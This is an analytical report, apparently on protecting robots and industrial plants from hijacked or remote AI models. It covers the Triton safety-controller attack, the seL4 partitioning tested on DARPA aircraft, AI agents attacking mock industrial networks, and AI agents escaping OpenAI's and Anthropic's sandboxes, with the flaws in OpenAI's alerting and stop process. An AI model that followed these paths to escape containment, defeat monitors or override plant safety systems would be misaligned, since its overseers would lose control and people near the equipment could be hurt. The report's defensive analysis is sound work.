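Maintenance laptops are harder to control because a technician plugs them in on the protected side and may have used them at another customer's site the day before. The operator could keep its own laptop for this work and never let it leave the building. That would have closed the route that Langner thinks Stuxnet took into Natanz, if someone had also checked the files contractors brought for it.

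Vendor access is the exception that most resembles Davis-Besse. A robot maker may offer to diagnose faults remotely, and when the fleet has stopped on a busy morning, staff may be tempted to connect a second, two-way line for the day. While that line is connected, traffic can bypass the one-way link.

FirstEnergy's first fix was to require a written record of every external connection to its internal network. A robot operator's list would have to be longer, because robots carry radios. A one-way link on the site's cable can't block traffic through a robot's own SIM card, or through the mobile modem a charging station uses to contact its maker. The operator has to remove those connections or switch them off before the link can protect the fleet.

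## A petrochemical plant whose safety controller was attacked

A safety controller is the last protection when a harmful order gets past every network barrier. In 2017, intruders loaded malware called Triton onto the safety controllers at a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down twice without physical damage, but the reasons it avoided damage are only partly reassuring.

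### What a safety controller does

A refinery's ordinary control system adjusts valves, pumps and burners to keep temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. The safety controller stops the process when a reading passes a limit. The safety controllers at the Saudi plant were Triconex models from the French company Schneider Electric. E&E News compares them to a household circuit breaker, which trips automatically.

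A safety controller reacts to sensor readings rather than commands, so it also protects against harmful commands from an authorised sender. If a hijacked remote model overheated a furnace, the controller would still shut the furnace down at the temperature limit, as long as the model couldn't change that limit.

That is largely why engineers try to keep safety controllers independent of ordinary control. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), an industry group's guidance on the international standard for such systems, gives several reasons. If one computer did both jobs, the fault that let the pressure rise could also disable the response. Engineers change the ordinary control system far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety functions or rechecking them all. Separation also helps with security, because a change to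 the control system, whether by an engineer or an intruder, should leave the safety system unchanged. The association notes that security risks grow as the two systems become more integrated, but that integrated designs were becoming more common.

### From the office network to the safety controllers

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) and E&E News identify the plant as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast, though Hart Energy notes that the US indictment doesn't name it. The intruders entered the office network through a badly configured firewall. Idaho National Laboratory says they had entered by May 2017, while the head of Dragos thought they had been inside since 2014.

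The plant had a buffer network between its office and control networks, as NIST recommends. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, said the design was secure "on paper" but the buffer's firewall settings were insecure, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). The intruders used stolen logins to get from a server that stored plant data to an engineering workstation on the control network. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that this workstation was also connected to the safety controllers, so the intruders had no further network boundary to cross.

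The one remaining barrier was a mechanical switch on each controller. A controller accepted new code only if someone had turned its switch to "program" with a physical key, which can't be done over a network. But staff had left some of the switches in that position, and according to E&E News, those were the only controllers the intruders could overwrite.

It isn't clear why the keys were in the wrong position at this plant. Yehonatan Kfir, of the security company Radiflow, says operators often leave keys in that position so that engineers can make changes remotely. The plant's screens showed alarms about the key positions. Idaho National Laboratory reports that operators dismissed them because their procedures only required them to acknowledge these alarms once a day.

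### Two shutdowns and a missed warning

On 2 June the intruders installed an early version of Triton on one controller. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and triggered an emergency shutdown. The shutdown lasted a week, and nobody recognised that an attack had caused it.

Accounts differ on whose mistake this was. Gutmanis said that Schneider had examined the equipment and wrongly blamed a mechanical failure. Schneider replied that its staff had not been on site, and that the plant had removed the processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Disconnecting the processors from power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could check only whether they worked, and they did. The plant restarted with the intruders still in its network, which gave them another two months to work on their code.

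At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers began a safety shutdown because their program code had failed a check between their redundant processors. The engineers in the control room had noticed nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. The shutdown lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory says the whole plant shut down, while E&E News says part of it did.

This time the company called in security specialists, who found the malware. The safety controllers handled dangerous equipment, including burners, and Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. Some weeks later the intruders were back on the office network, searching a file server for records of how the company had responded.

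### How much was luck

Most of the plant's defences had failed by August: the office firewall, the buffer network, the separation between the control and safety systems, the key switches and alarm handling. The defences that worked were the controllers' own fault check and the design rule that a failed check stops the process.

Sources disagree about how much credit the check deserves. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* says the system "behaved as it was supposed to". The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) traces the anomaly the controllers detected to bugs in the malware. Gutmanis thought the company "got lucky". Mandiant's investigators judged, with moderate confidence, that the attacker had accidentally shut down the plant while preparing to cause physical damage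 (The Washington Times, 2017).

These accounts are compatible. The attackers made an error, and a check in the controllers' design responded to it by causing a stop. Without that check, the controllers might have kept running in a damaged state, and nobody would have known that the plant had lost its protection. The same thing happened twice, which suggests that the design was partly responsible for the stops.

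But a check between processors is meant to detect signs of a malfunction, so malware that causes none could pass it. In August, Triton copied itself to more controllers over a period of hours before the shutdown, so the check apparently didn't catch it at first. Turning the keys back wouldn't have helped by then either. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, the US government's analysis of the malware, found that an attacker on the safety network could use it whatever position the key switch was in.

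The attackers could also have corrected their mistakes. According to an early version of the government's analysis, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2017), there was no reason to think they hadn't. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have since confirmed in test environments what Triton can do. In June 2018, a new version of Schneider's controller fixed the flaw that Triton had exploited, but the FBI warned almost four years later that older versions were still in use.

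The plant was also fortunate that nothing dangerous seems to have happened while the malware was in place, because a disabled safety controller does no harm until the process becomes dangerous. The intruders had got into the ordinary control system too, so they could perhaps have created the danger themselves. Sources told E&E News that the intruders probably meant to keep their access and wait.

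So the case is good evidence that safety controllers handle malfunctions well, but not that they can withstand a competent attack. A plant shouldn't count on the next attacker making the same kind of error, particularly now that AI models can help write and test code.

### Sanctions and an indictment

The US government blames a Moscow research institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM). In October 2020 the Treasury sanctioned it for activities that undermine cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government. Orrick's *OFAC sanctions Russian government research institution connected to malware* (2020) explains that the sanctions block any property the institute has under US jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from dealing with it.

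In March 2022 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists three charges, two of which carry up to 20 years in prison. It also alleges that in 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them. No court has tested these allegations. In 2018 the security company FireEye linked the institute to the attack, but said it had no specific evidence of who wrote Triton.

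### When a safety layer is independent

The Saudi plant's safety controllers were separate devices from its ordinary controllers, but this didn't protect them. Real independence seems to require four conditions, and the plant apparently met only the first and the last.

A safety system needs its own sensors, controllers and shut-off valves. If it takes its pressure reading from the same sensor as the control system, one false reading can cause both to respond wrongly. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, also recommends using different kinds of technology, such as relief valves. High pressure pushes a spring-loaded relief valve open, and the valve contains no program for an intruder to change. Jeffries and colleagues suggest building some safety functions from electrical relays for a similar reason.

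The plant's weak point was a workstation that could reach both systems. The FBI advises owners to connect workstations that program safety controllers to the safety network and no other, and to send readings out through a one-way link. Staff also need different logins for the two systems, or an intruder who steals one set can get into both.

Complete separation has drawbacks. *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, by Jamal and Daniels, describes them for four common designs. Jamal works at Petro Rabigh, and Daniels works at Saudi Aramco, which owns part of Petro Rabigh.

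| Design | Link between control and safety systems | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | None | The safety system stays predictable if an intruder takes over ordinary control | Operators watch two sets of screens, and staff carry files in and out, often on USB drives |
| Interfaced | Direct connections for selected data | Operators see safety readings on their usual screens | More engineering work, and less information for tracing faults |
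| Integrated, restricted | Shared network with firewalls or similar limits | Full information in one place, at lower cost | An intruder may get through the firewall |
| Integrated, open | Shared network without limits | Easiest to manage | Serious exposure, and a breach of the industry standard |

The connections in the interfaced design can carry both readings and requests to bypass a safety function. Staff need bypasses for maintenance, but a remote model that could send such a request could switch off the protection meant to contain it. A connection that only sends readings out gives operators most of the benefit without that risk.

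**Program changes only with a person present.** A key switch can't check the updates that staff carry in, but it can limit program changes to the few minutes when a technician is at the cabinet. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises plants to remove the key and lock it away, and to show an alarm whenever a switch is in the program position. The Saudi plant had this alarm and was still attacked, so the alarm helps only if someone is required to find out why it is on.

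Engineers can build a fuel valve so that electricity holds it open and a spring closes it. A cut cable, a crashed controller or a failed check then removes the power, and the valve closes without a command. An intruder can't prevent this by blocking a message. If the valve needed a "close" command over the network, a network failure could leave it open. Some equipment, such as a cooling pump, has to keep running to be safe, so it needs backup power or another safe state.

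### The cost of a safe stop

Stopping a plant is itself harmful. Petro Rabigh lost 17 days of production over two shutdowns, in at least part of the complex. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue from the second shutdown at about $938,000, which seems far too low. E&E News gives the company's annual sales as more than $9 billion, or roughly a million dollars an hour, so even a partial shutdown of ten days probably cost much more.

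An attacker can also cause a stop on purpose. Security Boulevard (2019) notes that the intruders could have used Triton simply to shut the plant down. Keeping the safety controller independent doesn't fully prevent this, because an intruder or a hijacked model that controls only the ordinary system can push the pressure up to the limit, and a working safety controller then has to stop the process.

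But anyone with that much control can usually halt production without using the safety controller. The intruders in Poland halted it at the smaller heat plant by stopping the process controllers. A safety controller therefore adds fairly little to an attacker's power to interrupt work, and it removes much of their power to injure people. Lost production is also easier to recover from than deaths or injuries. E&E News compares the possible result at Petro Rabigh to the 2005 refinery explosion in Texas City, which killed 15 people.

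This reply is weaker where people depend on the service. Stopping a heat plant in a hard frost could endanger its customers, so the owner may need a second plant or a way to run at reduced output. Jeffries and colleagues recommend extra physical protection partly so that operators can accept the risk of running a plant while staff repair its safety system. Frequent false stops also give managers a reason to bypass the controller.

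The stops at Petro Rabigh cost the company revenue, but they also exposed the intruders. The company missed the chance to discover them in June, partly because the evidence vanished when the processors lost power. After an unexplained stop, staff should save the contents of the controller's memory before disconnecting it, and keep the plant shut down until they have considered an attack as well as a broken part.

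## A helicopter whose software partitions held

At Petro Rabigh, attackers needed only one compromised workstation to rewrite the safety controllers. The same problem can arise inside a single vehicle, where hostile software may run alongside the steering software. In 2012 the US defence research agency DARPA launched High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to build vehicle software that could withstand such an attack, according to Avionics Magazine's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016).

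The programme's aircraft researchers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA first hired professional testers to attack the original versions. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by three DARPA managers, reports that the testers connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and flew it themselves. They compromised the helicopter within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) points out that they could then have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

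### How a separation kernel divides a computer

The researchers rebuilt much of the software on both aircraft around a kernel called seL4. A kernel is the core of an operating system, the part that has full control of the processor and memory. The Linux kernel has many millions of lines of code. seL4 has about 10,000, because it does little more than keep programs apart and pass messages between them. Engineers call a kernel that divides a computer into sealed partitions a separation kernel. On the HACMS aircraft it worked roughly like this:

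1. The designers listed the components and which of them could exchange messages. When the computer started, a small program gave each component its own memory and permissions according to that list.
2. Whenever a component tried to read or write memory, the processor looked up the address in a table that only the kernel could change. If the table had no entry for that memory, the attempt failed.
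3. To send a message, a component needed a "capability", a permit for one particular channel. The kernel stored the permits itself, so a component couldn't forge one.
4. The kernel refused every request that lacked a permit, and no component could ever collect more permissions than the original list allowed.

This works like network segmentation inside a single computer, with the kernel in place of the firewall. The intruder in Poland could rewrite the firewall's rules, but administrator rights inside a partition give no control over the kernel. A whole Linux system can run in a partition, and seL4 runs it as an ordinary program without special privileges.

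Each aircraft had a flight computer, which kept it stable and controlled its movement, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. On the quadcopter's mission computer, the camera software and Wi-Fi ran on Linux in one partition. A separate component checked that each order came from the ground station, and only that component could pass orders towards the flight computer, so hostile camera software had no other path to the motors. The Jeep had a chip in a similar position, but that chip accepted replacement software from anyone.

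### Testers who started on board

The programme had three 18-month phases, and the testers returned at the end of each. They had the source code and all the design documents, and Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they attended design meetings. Attacks that required physical access were initially excluded, because DARPA was mainly worried about remote attacks that could hit many vehicles at once.

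| Test | What the attackers had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft | Six weeks, source code and documents | They took control of both |
| Quadcopter after the first phase | The same, attacking by radio | They could not get in |
| Both aircraft after the second phase | The same, plus administrator rights in the Linux partition | They could not leave the partition or disturb the flight |
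| Helicopter flight in February 2017 | Rogue camera software and an infected USB device on board | The attack compromised some subsystems, and the helicopter flew on safely |

The second phase is the most useful for judging the partitions. DARPA gave the testers full control of the Linux partition from the start, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, and let them run any code they wanted there. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. Fisher and colleagues report that the camera application was "totally destroyed" but everything the aircraft needed to fly kept working.

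The 2017 flight had a safety pilot on board, who never touched the controls. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks, both of which failed. In one, a tampered-with maintenance device replaced the USB drive that normally recorded flight data, and released a virus that tried to spread through the mission computer. In the other, the camera software tried to change the helicopter's route to send it into airspace marked as forbidden for the test.

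The HACMS testers tried to cross the barrier and started right next to it, whereas the intruders at Wolf Creek may never have tried to reach the plant's controls. This makes the HACMS result much better evidence than an absence of reported break-ins.

The sample is small, with one hired team testing two aircraft, and the people who ran the programme or built the software wrote the main accounts. The team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack", which is weaker than unbreakable. DARPA (2025) also notes that the exercises found weaknesses. The builders could fix these between rounds, so they had several chances to learn how this team worked.

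In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference and invited attendees to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's creators, reported that they failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how testers had hijacked a conventional version through its camera, by overwriting the keys that protected its link to the ground. DEF CON brought in new attackers, but it lasts only a few days, and even six weeks is short compared with the half-year that intruders spent inside the Ukrainian power companies.

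### What the proof covers

Besides these tests, the case for seL4 rests on a mathematical proof that the kernel is correct. The kernel's developers wrote the proof, and a computer program has checked every step. Fisher and colleagues put the proof's length at about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of the kernel. Writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took another 11, not counting nine spent on tools and methods.

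The central proof shows that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification describes, a property called functional correctness. Further proofs show that this specification keeps programs apart. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists three properties: a program can't change data without permission (integrity), learn another program's information without permission (confidentiality), or interfere with another program's access to resources (availability). For some versions, the developers have also proved that the machine code matches the source code, so a faulty compiler can't undo the guarantee.

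A failed attack shows only that the system withstood that attack, while the proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of, provided its assumptions hold. The tests were a way to look for mistakes in those assumptions, which Klein and colleagues give as one reason for letting the testers start with so much access.

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets the assumptions out. The hardware has to work properly, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct, because the main proof leaves them out. Devices that can write directly to memory also have to behave. Robots may have several of these, such as network cards and the chips that run AI models. Extra hardware can restrict which memory such a device reaches, but the designers have to include it and set it up correctly.

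The proof also depends on the list of components and channels. If a designer mistakenly lets the camera software write to the motor controller's memory, seL4 will allow it. HACMS used tools that generate the detailed settings from a simpler design and, for part of this process, a proof that the two match. A person still has to decide whether the design itself is safe.

The seL4 proofs also don't cover timing leaks. A program can sometimes infer what another program on the same processor is doing from how long its own work takes. Sison (2026) describes earlier tests on x86 and Arm processors that lacked the instructions needed to clear many of the traces behind these leaks, so software could not close every leak. A timing leak can't turn a motor by itself, but it might reveal a secret key, and an outsider with the right key could send the robot orders that pass every check.

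The proofs covered the HACMS aircraft less completely than the publicity might suggest. In 2018 Klein and colleagues reported the full set of proofs for seL4 on one type of 32-bit Arm processor, but only a proof of functional correctness for the version that uses such a processor's features to host another operating system. Both aircraft hosted Linux, so the isolation proofs probably didn't fully apply to the kernels they flew with. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof, which the team accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. The flight results are good evidence that the design worked in practice, but the proofs alone can't account for all of them.

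The isolation proofs now also cover 64-bit Arm processors, which many newer robots use. Proofcraft, a company that maintains the proofs, completed this work in August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026).

### What AI has found in seL4 and Linux

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional defects in the verified code since the developers finished the correctness proof in 2009, but it has found small defects in every category of code that the proofs don't cover. An attacker can ignore the verified code and look for defects in the rest.

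*seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, 2026) gives two examples. One flaw could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors, which would stop every partition on the computer at once. The proofs for some of the affected versions didn't rule out this flaw because they assumed that certain code for managing the processor's cache was correct. To cause the crash, an attacker needed permissions that systems built with the usual seL4 tools don't give their components, and the HACMS team used one of those tools. The other flaw, in an unproved x86 version, let a hostile guest system run its own code inside the kernel, with help from the program that manages the guest, and so escape its partition completely.

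AI companies have started to look for such flaws too. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the problems fixed in the next release, 17.0.0. All the work on that release concerned unproved versions or code that the proofs don't cover. The announcement doesn't describe Anthropic's method, but the company probably used its own models. If so, the result is modest evidence that the proved code withstands AI bug hunting, and a good reason to keep the unproved code small.

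Linux fared much worse. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that an automated system had found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let someone with limited access gain greater control. The run cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw, and also produced patches. A robot designer should now expect an attacker with even limited access to a Linux computer to obtain administrator rights fairly cheaply, so DARPA was less generous than it may have looked when it gave its testers those rights.

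A small kernel without a proof may not be enough either. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes critical flaws in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built around small kernels. All three had far less code to search for flaws than Linux does.

### Partitions inside a robot

A robot often has the same mixture of software as the helicopter, with camera processing, the connection to the maker's cloud and perhaps an AI model running close to the programs that move its legs or arms. Laflamme's attack on the Unitree G1 gave him control of the computer that handles walking. If a robot keeps its walking controller in a separate partition, an intruder who takes over the cloud software still has to get through a narrow channel to reach the legs.

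Klein and colleagues describe how to add partitions to an existing vehicle. Engineers first run the old software unchanged, as a guest on top of seL4, which brings no security benefit yet. They then split it into several guests with as few channels between them as possible. Next they rewrite the most important parts as small programs that run directly on seL4. Finally, they check what each part could do to the others. Boeing's own engineers did most of this work on the helicopter, whose original mission software had 87,000 lines. HACMS researchers also studied how to apply their methods to small military ground robots, which is far short of using them on robots in daily service.

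The helicopter could fly without its camera, an advantage that many robots lack. For example, a robot arm that gets every movement command from an AI model can't work without the model. Partitions can stop the model from rewriting the motor controller or switching off its limits, but the model's commands still have to pass through a permitted channel. Klein and colleagues accept that their approach is less useful when safety depends on large components that the designers have to trust.

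A remote model is in a stronger position than the hostile camera because it sends orders, as the authorised operator does through the helicopter's ground station. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it would be a mistake to restrict a military operator in advance. They write that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". The component that checked orders on the quadcopter would also have forwarded a hijacked model's orders.

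The last phase of HACMS partly addressed this. The researchers added a geofence, a program that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area. On the helicopter, they proved the program correct, and seL4 protected it from tampering. Because a geofence checks what the vehicle is doing, it can stop some harmful orders no matter who sent them. It could keep a warehouse robot out of the staff canteen, but it would not stop the robot from hitting someone in an aisle where it is allowed to drive. Preventing that requires other limits, and partitions can protect the programs that enforce them.

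*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) supports using both HACMS-style software and runtime monitoring, which checks a drone's behaviour during operation. It describes an attack that threatens HACMS-style software as well as drones that rely on monitoring alone.

The proofs also do not yet fully cover the main computers in most robots, which have several processor cores. The seL4 Foundation has found defects in the version of its kernel that shares work among cores. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a proof for several cores as work in progress. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a simpler arrangement, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

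A robot's balance program has to run on schedule even when a vision program would otherwise take up all the processor's time. In June 2026 Proofcraft proved the correctness of a version of seL4 designed to run urgent and less urgent programs together, though so far only on RISC-V processors. The same month it extended the proofs against information leaks, which had required a single fixed timetable, to systems that switch between timetables as they run. A robot could, for example, give programs longer turns while it starts up and shorter ones once it has to react to people.

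A robot maker can avoid some of these difficulties by using two computers, as the helicopter did. The AI and vision software can run on an ordinary Linux machine with as many cores as it needs. A small single-core computer running seL4 can check the Linux machine's orders before passing them to the motors. This works only if the Linux machine has no other connection to the motors.

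## AI agents tested against network boundaries

DARPA's human testers had six weeks to attack the original aircraft. In 2026, several organisations gave AI agents comparable tasks against industrial networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on simulated networks and published the results in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The consulting firm Booz Allen built a mock factory with real machinery, which Pogorelec describes in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). The security company Frenos asked models only to plan attacks, according to Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (2026).

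| | AISI | Booz Allen | Frenos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Attack a simulated control system in seven steps | Meet eight objectives in a mock factory | Write a complete attack plan |
| What the models had at the start | Access to the network | The boundaries of the network's subdivisions | Information about the target |
| Defences | No defenders or defensive tools | Firewalls, segmentation and security software | None, because the models attacked nothing |
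| Did real equipment move? | No | Yes, including a robot arm | No |
| What the tester sells | Nothing | Security services, some of them using AI | Security tests of industrial networks |

### Seven steps in a simulated control system

AISI's study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the control-system range (a practice network for attacks), the newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of seven steps, and the best attempt completed three. Even so, they were the first models to complete any of the steps reliably. They got much further on AISI's other range, a simulated company network with 32 steps, where the best attempt completed 22.

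These results were soon out of date. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole company-network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. The model failed the control-system range, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

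Later testing showed that the warning was sensible. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, provided by Anthropic, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the model had gone from failing the range to sometimes finishing it without a new product launch, so a fleet operator can't judge the threat from release announcements.

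An attacker can also get better results from the same model by paying for more computing. AISI measured computing in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% without requiring extra skill from the person running the model, and AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI says the trend is not a forecast, and its estimates for long tasks are based on only six examples. Still, a robot bought today may be in service for years, so it will probably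 face much more capable agents than those in any of these tests.

### A robot arm in a mock factory

Booz Allen's laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, contained hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robot arm. Its network had layered zones, like a working factory's, and no outside connection. Booz Allen gave the AI models no code, engineering documents or advice about industrial equipment, but they still met all eight objectives. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it.

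One model got from the outer boundary into the control zone in just over 16 minutes. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how fast agents usually are.

Under the test's rules, the models had to wait for a person's approval before taking any physical action. This kept the laboratory safe, but it wouldn't protect a real factory, because an attacker's agent would get its approval from the attacker. Approval protects a robot only if the robot requires it, or if commands to the robot must pass through a device that requires it and that the attacker doesn't control.

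Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, but the models often switched to another method or route. Equipment close to the machinery also blocked some commands. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models eventually met their objectives despite these obstacles.

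The factory's gateway, a computer that passed data and orders between the supervisory software and the equipment, had open, already approved connections to 14 devices across both production areas, including every controller the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could therefore reach both areas, however well a firewall separated them. A fleet manager has the same kind of access to every robot it directs. According to the model's output, it could also send real orders to the controllers while the operators' screens showed false readings, much as Stuxnet had done at Natanz.

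According to Pogorelec, the models mostly used the devices' own communication methods and factory passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. But a single run now combined work that would once have taken several specialists days. The factory passwords made the laboratory an easier target, but still a realistic one, since intruders found the same weakness at the Polish wind farms.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. *Andesite, Booz Allen Partner on AI Security Operations* (Smith, 2026) reports that the two companies are working together on AI-driven security operations. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen urges the United States to speed up the use of AI agents in both cyberattack and defence. The firm could not easily exaggerate whether the arm moved, but it chose how strong the laboratory's defences were, and that choice affects the 16-minute figure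 a good deal.

### Attack plans on paper

Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, of which 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. The others were far behind:

| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
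| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Oddly, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did better than three models that Frenos classed as frontier. Some of the weaker performers may have refused to help, but outsiders can't check because Frenos did not disclose which models it tested.

The test included enough attempts to make the 90% figure fairly precise. It is less clear what the figure means for a real site, because a plan that looks right can still fail at the first firewall. Frenos also gave the models information about their targets that a real attacker would have to steal or guess, and ZionSiphon's developers apparently guessed wrong. The test therefore suggests that an attacker who already has a site's documents no longer needs much expertise to use them. Robot operators have good reason to protect their site maps, network diagrams and configuration files, even though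 these files cannot control a robot by themselves.

Harry Thomas, Frenos's co-founder, said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that a better one might have improved the scores. His claim is plausible, though Frenos benefits if customers believe it.

### AI-written scripts aimed at real controllers

On 19 August 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned of a real campaign against industrial controllers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that unidentified attackers were searching the internet for Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. The water, energy and farming industries use such controllers to run pumps and monitor processes. The attackers used AI to generate their scripts and disguised them as ordinary monitoring tools.

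The agencies called this an "active threat", but the activity they described was reconnaissance and preparation. They thought the attackers probably meant to cause physical effects later. The advisory confirms that attackers use AI against this kind of equipment, but it does not establish how much harm the AI has enabled.

In May 2026 Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. Pogorelec writes that the AI identified a management page for water systems as a possible route to the industrial equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached that equipment, and the AI had not invented any new form of attack.

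The agencies told owners to take the Siemens controllers off the internet, install updates and watch for intruders. This advice would have been familiar ten years earlier. An AI-written script is no more able than a human-written one to reach a controller with no internet connection.

Owners may not know the connection exists. Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, pointed out that, according to the advisory, most users of exposed controllers are unaware of the exposure because an outside supplier created it. Davis-Besse had the same problem in 2003 with its consultant's data line. In a robot fleet, the supplier might be the robot maker, the firm that services the charging stations or the company that installed the Wi-Fi.

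### How OpenAI isolated its own models

All these tests and attacks concerned the isolation of machines. OpenAI's research environment is a well-documented attempt to isolate the model instead. The company trains and tests new models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that are supposed to limit what a model can reach.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced stronger controls, a research model reached the public internet from a sandbox that should have prevented it. Anthropic has also admitted that its agents left a test environment and broke into three organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

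Nobody had hijacked the September model, which makes the case unusually relevant to a remote model that pursues goals its operators don't want. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) contains OpenAI's rules from August, which can be compared with what happened in September. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times for September.

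| Stage | Rule in August | 20 September | Design in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes after monitoring picks up the activity | About 12 minutes after the model's first successful contact | Monitoring alerts the security team |
| Human response | Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a critical alert is false | A staff member acknowledged the alert after three minutes | The run pauses without waiting for staff |
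| Stop | Staff pause the activity if they are still unsure | The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about 2.5 hours after the alert | Output ends within 35 seconds of a halt order |

OpenAI's detection worked well, whereas an intruder in the Polish heat plant's network went unnoticed for days. OpenAI's problem came after the alert. If the alert was critical, the August rule gave staff half an hour to rule out a false alarm or pause the run, but they took about two and a half hours.

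Stan gives no reason for the delay. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed the automatic stop had worked. Acknowledging an alert does not by itself stop the model. Similarly, operators at Petro Rabigh acknowledged the alarms about the key switches once a day but left the keys where they were.

#### Monitoring every token

OpenAI could detect the breach quickly partly because it could monitor the model's internal activity. Its August system uses small detectors to check this activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

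A warehouse that rents a remote model can't inspect the model's internal activity, so it depends on the provider for this kind of monitoring. It can still monitor the commands it receives. Either method may fail to stop a bad command in time, because an alert that takes minutes comes after the robot has acted. A remote model that sends an arm ten commands a second, like the one in the first section, would send 7,200 in 12 minutes.

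#### The redesign

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped. In late October and November, it described a new design.

OpenAI's largest change was to take frontier training off the live internet. In August it had aimed for controls that would hold even if an attacker compromised one job or supporting service, but the September incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions. Under the new design, OpenAI runs the work in separate virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware) and cuts the training cluster's internet connection at the network and cloud equipment.

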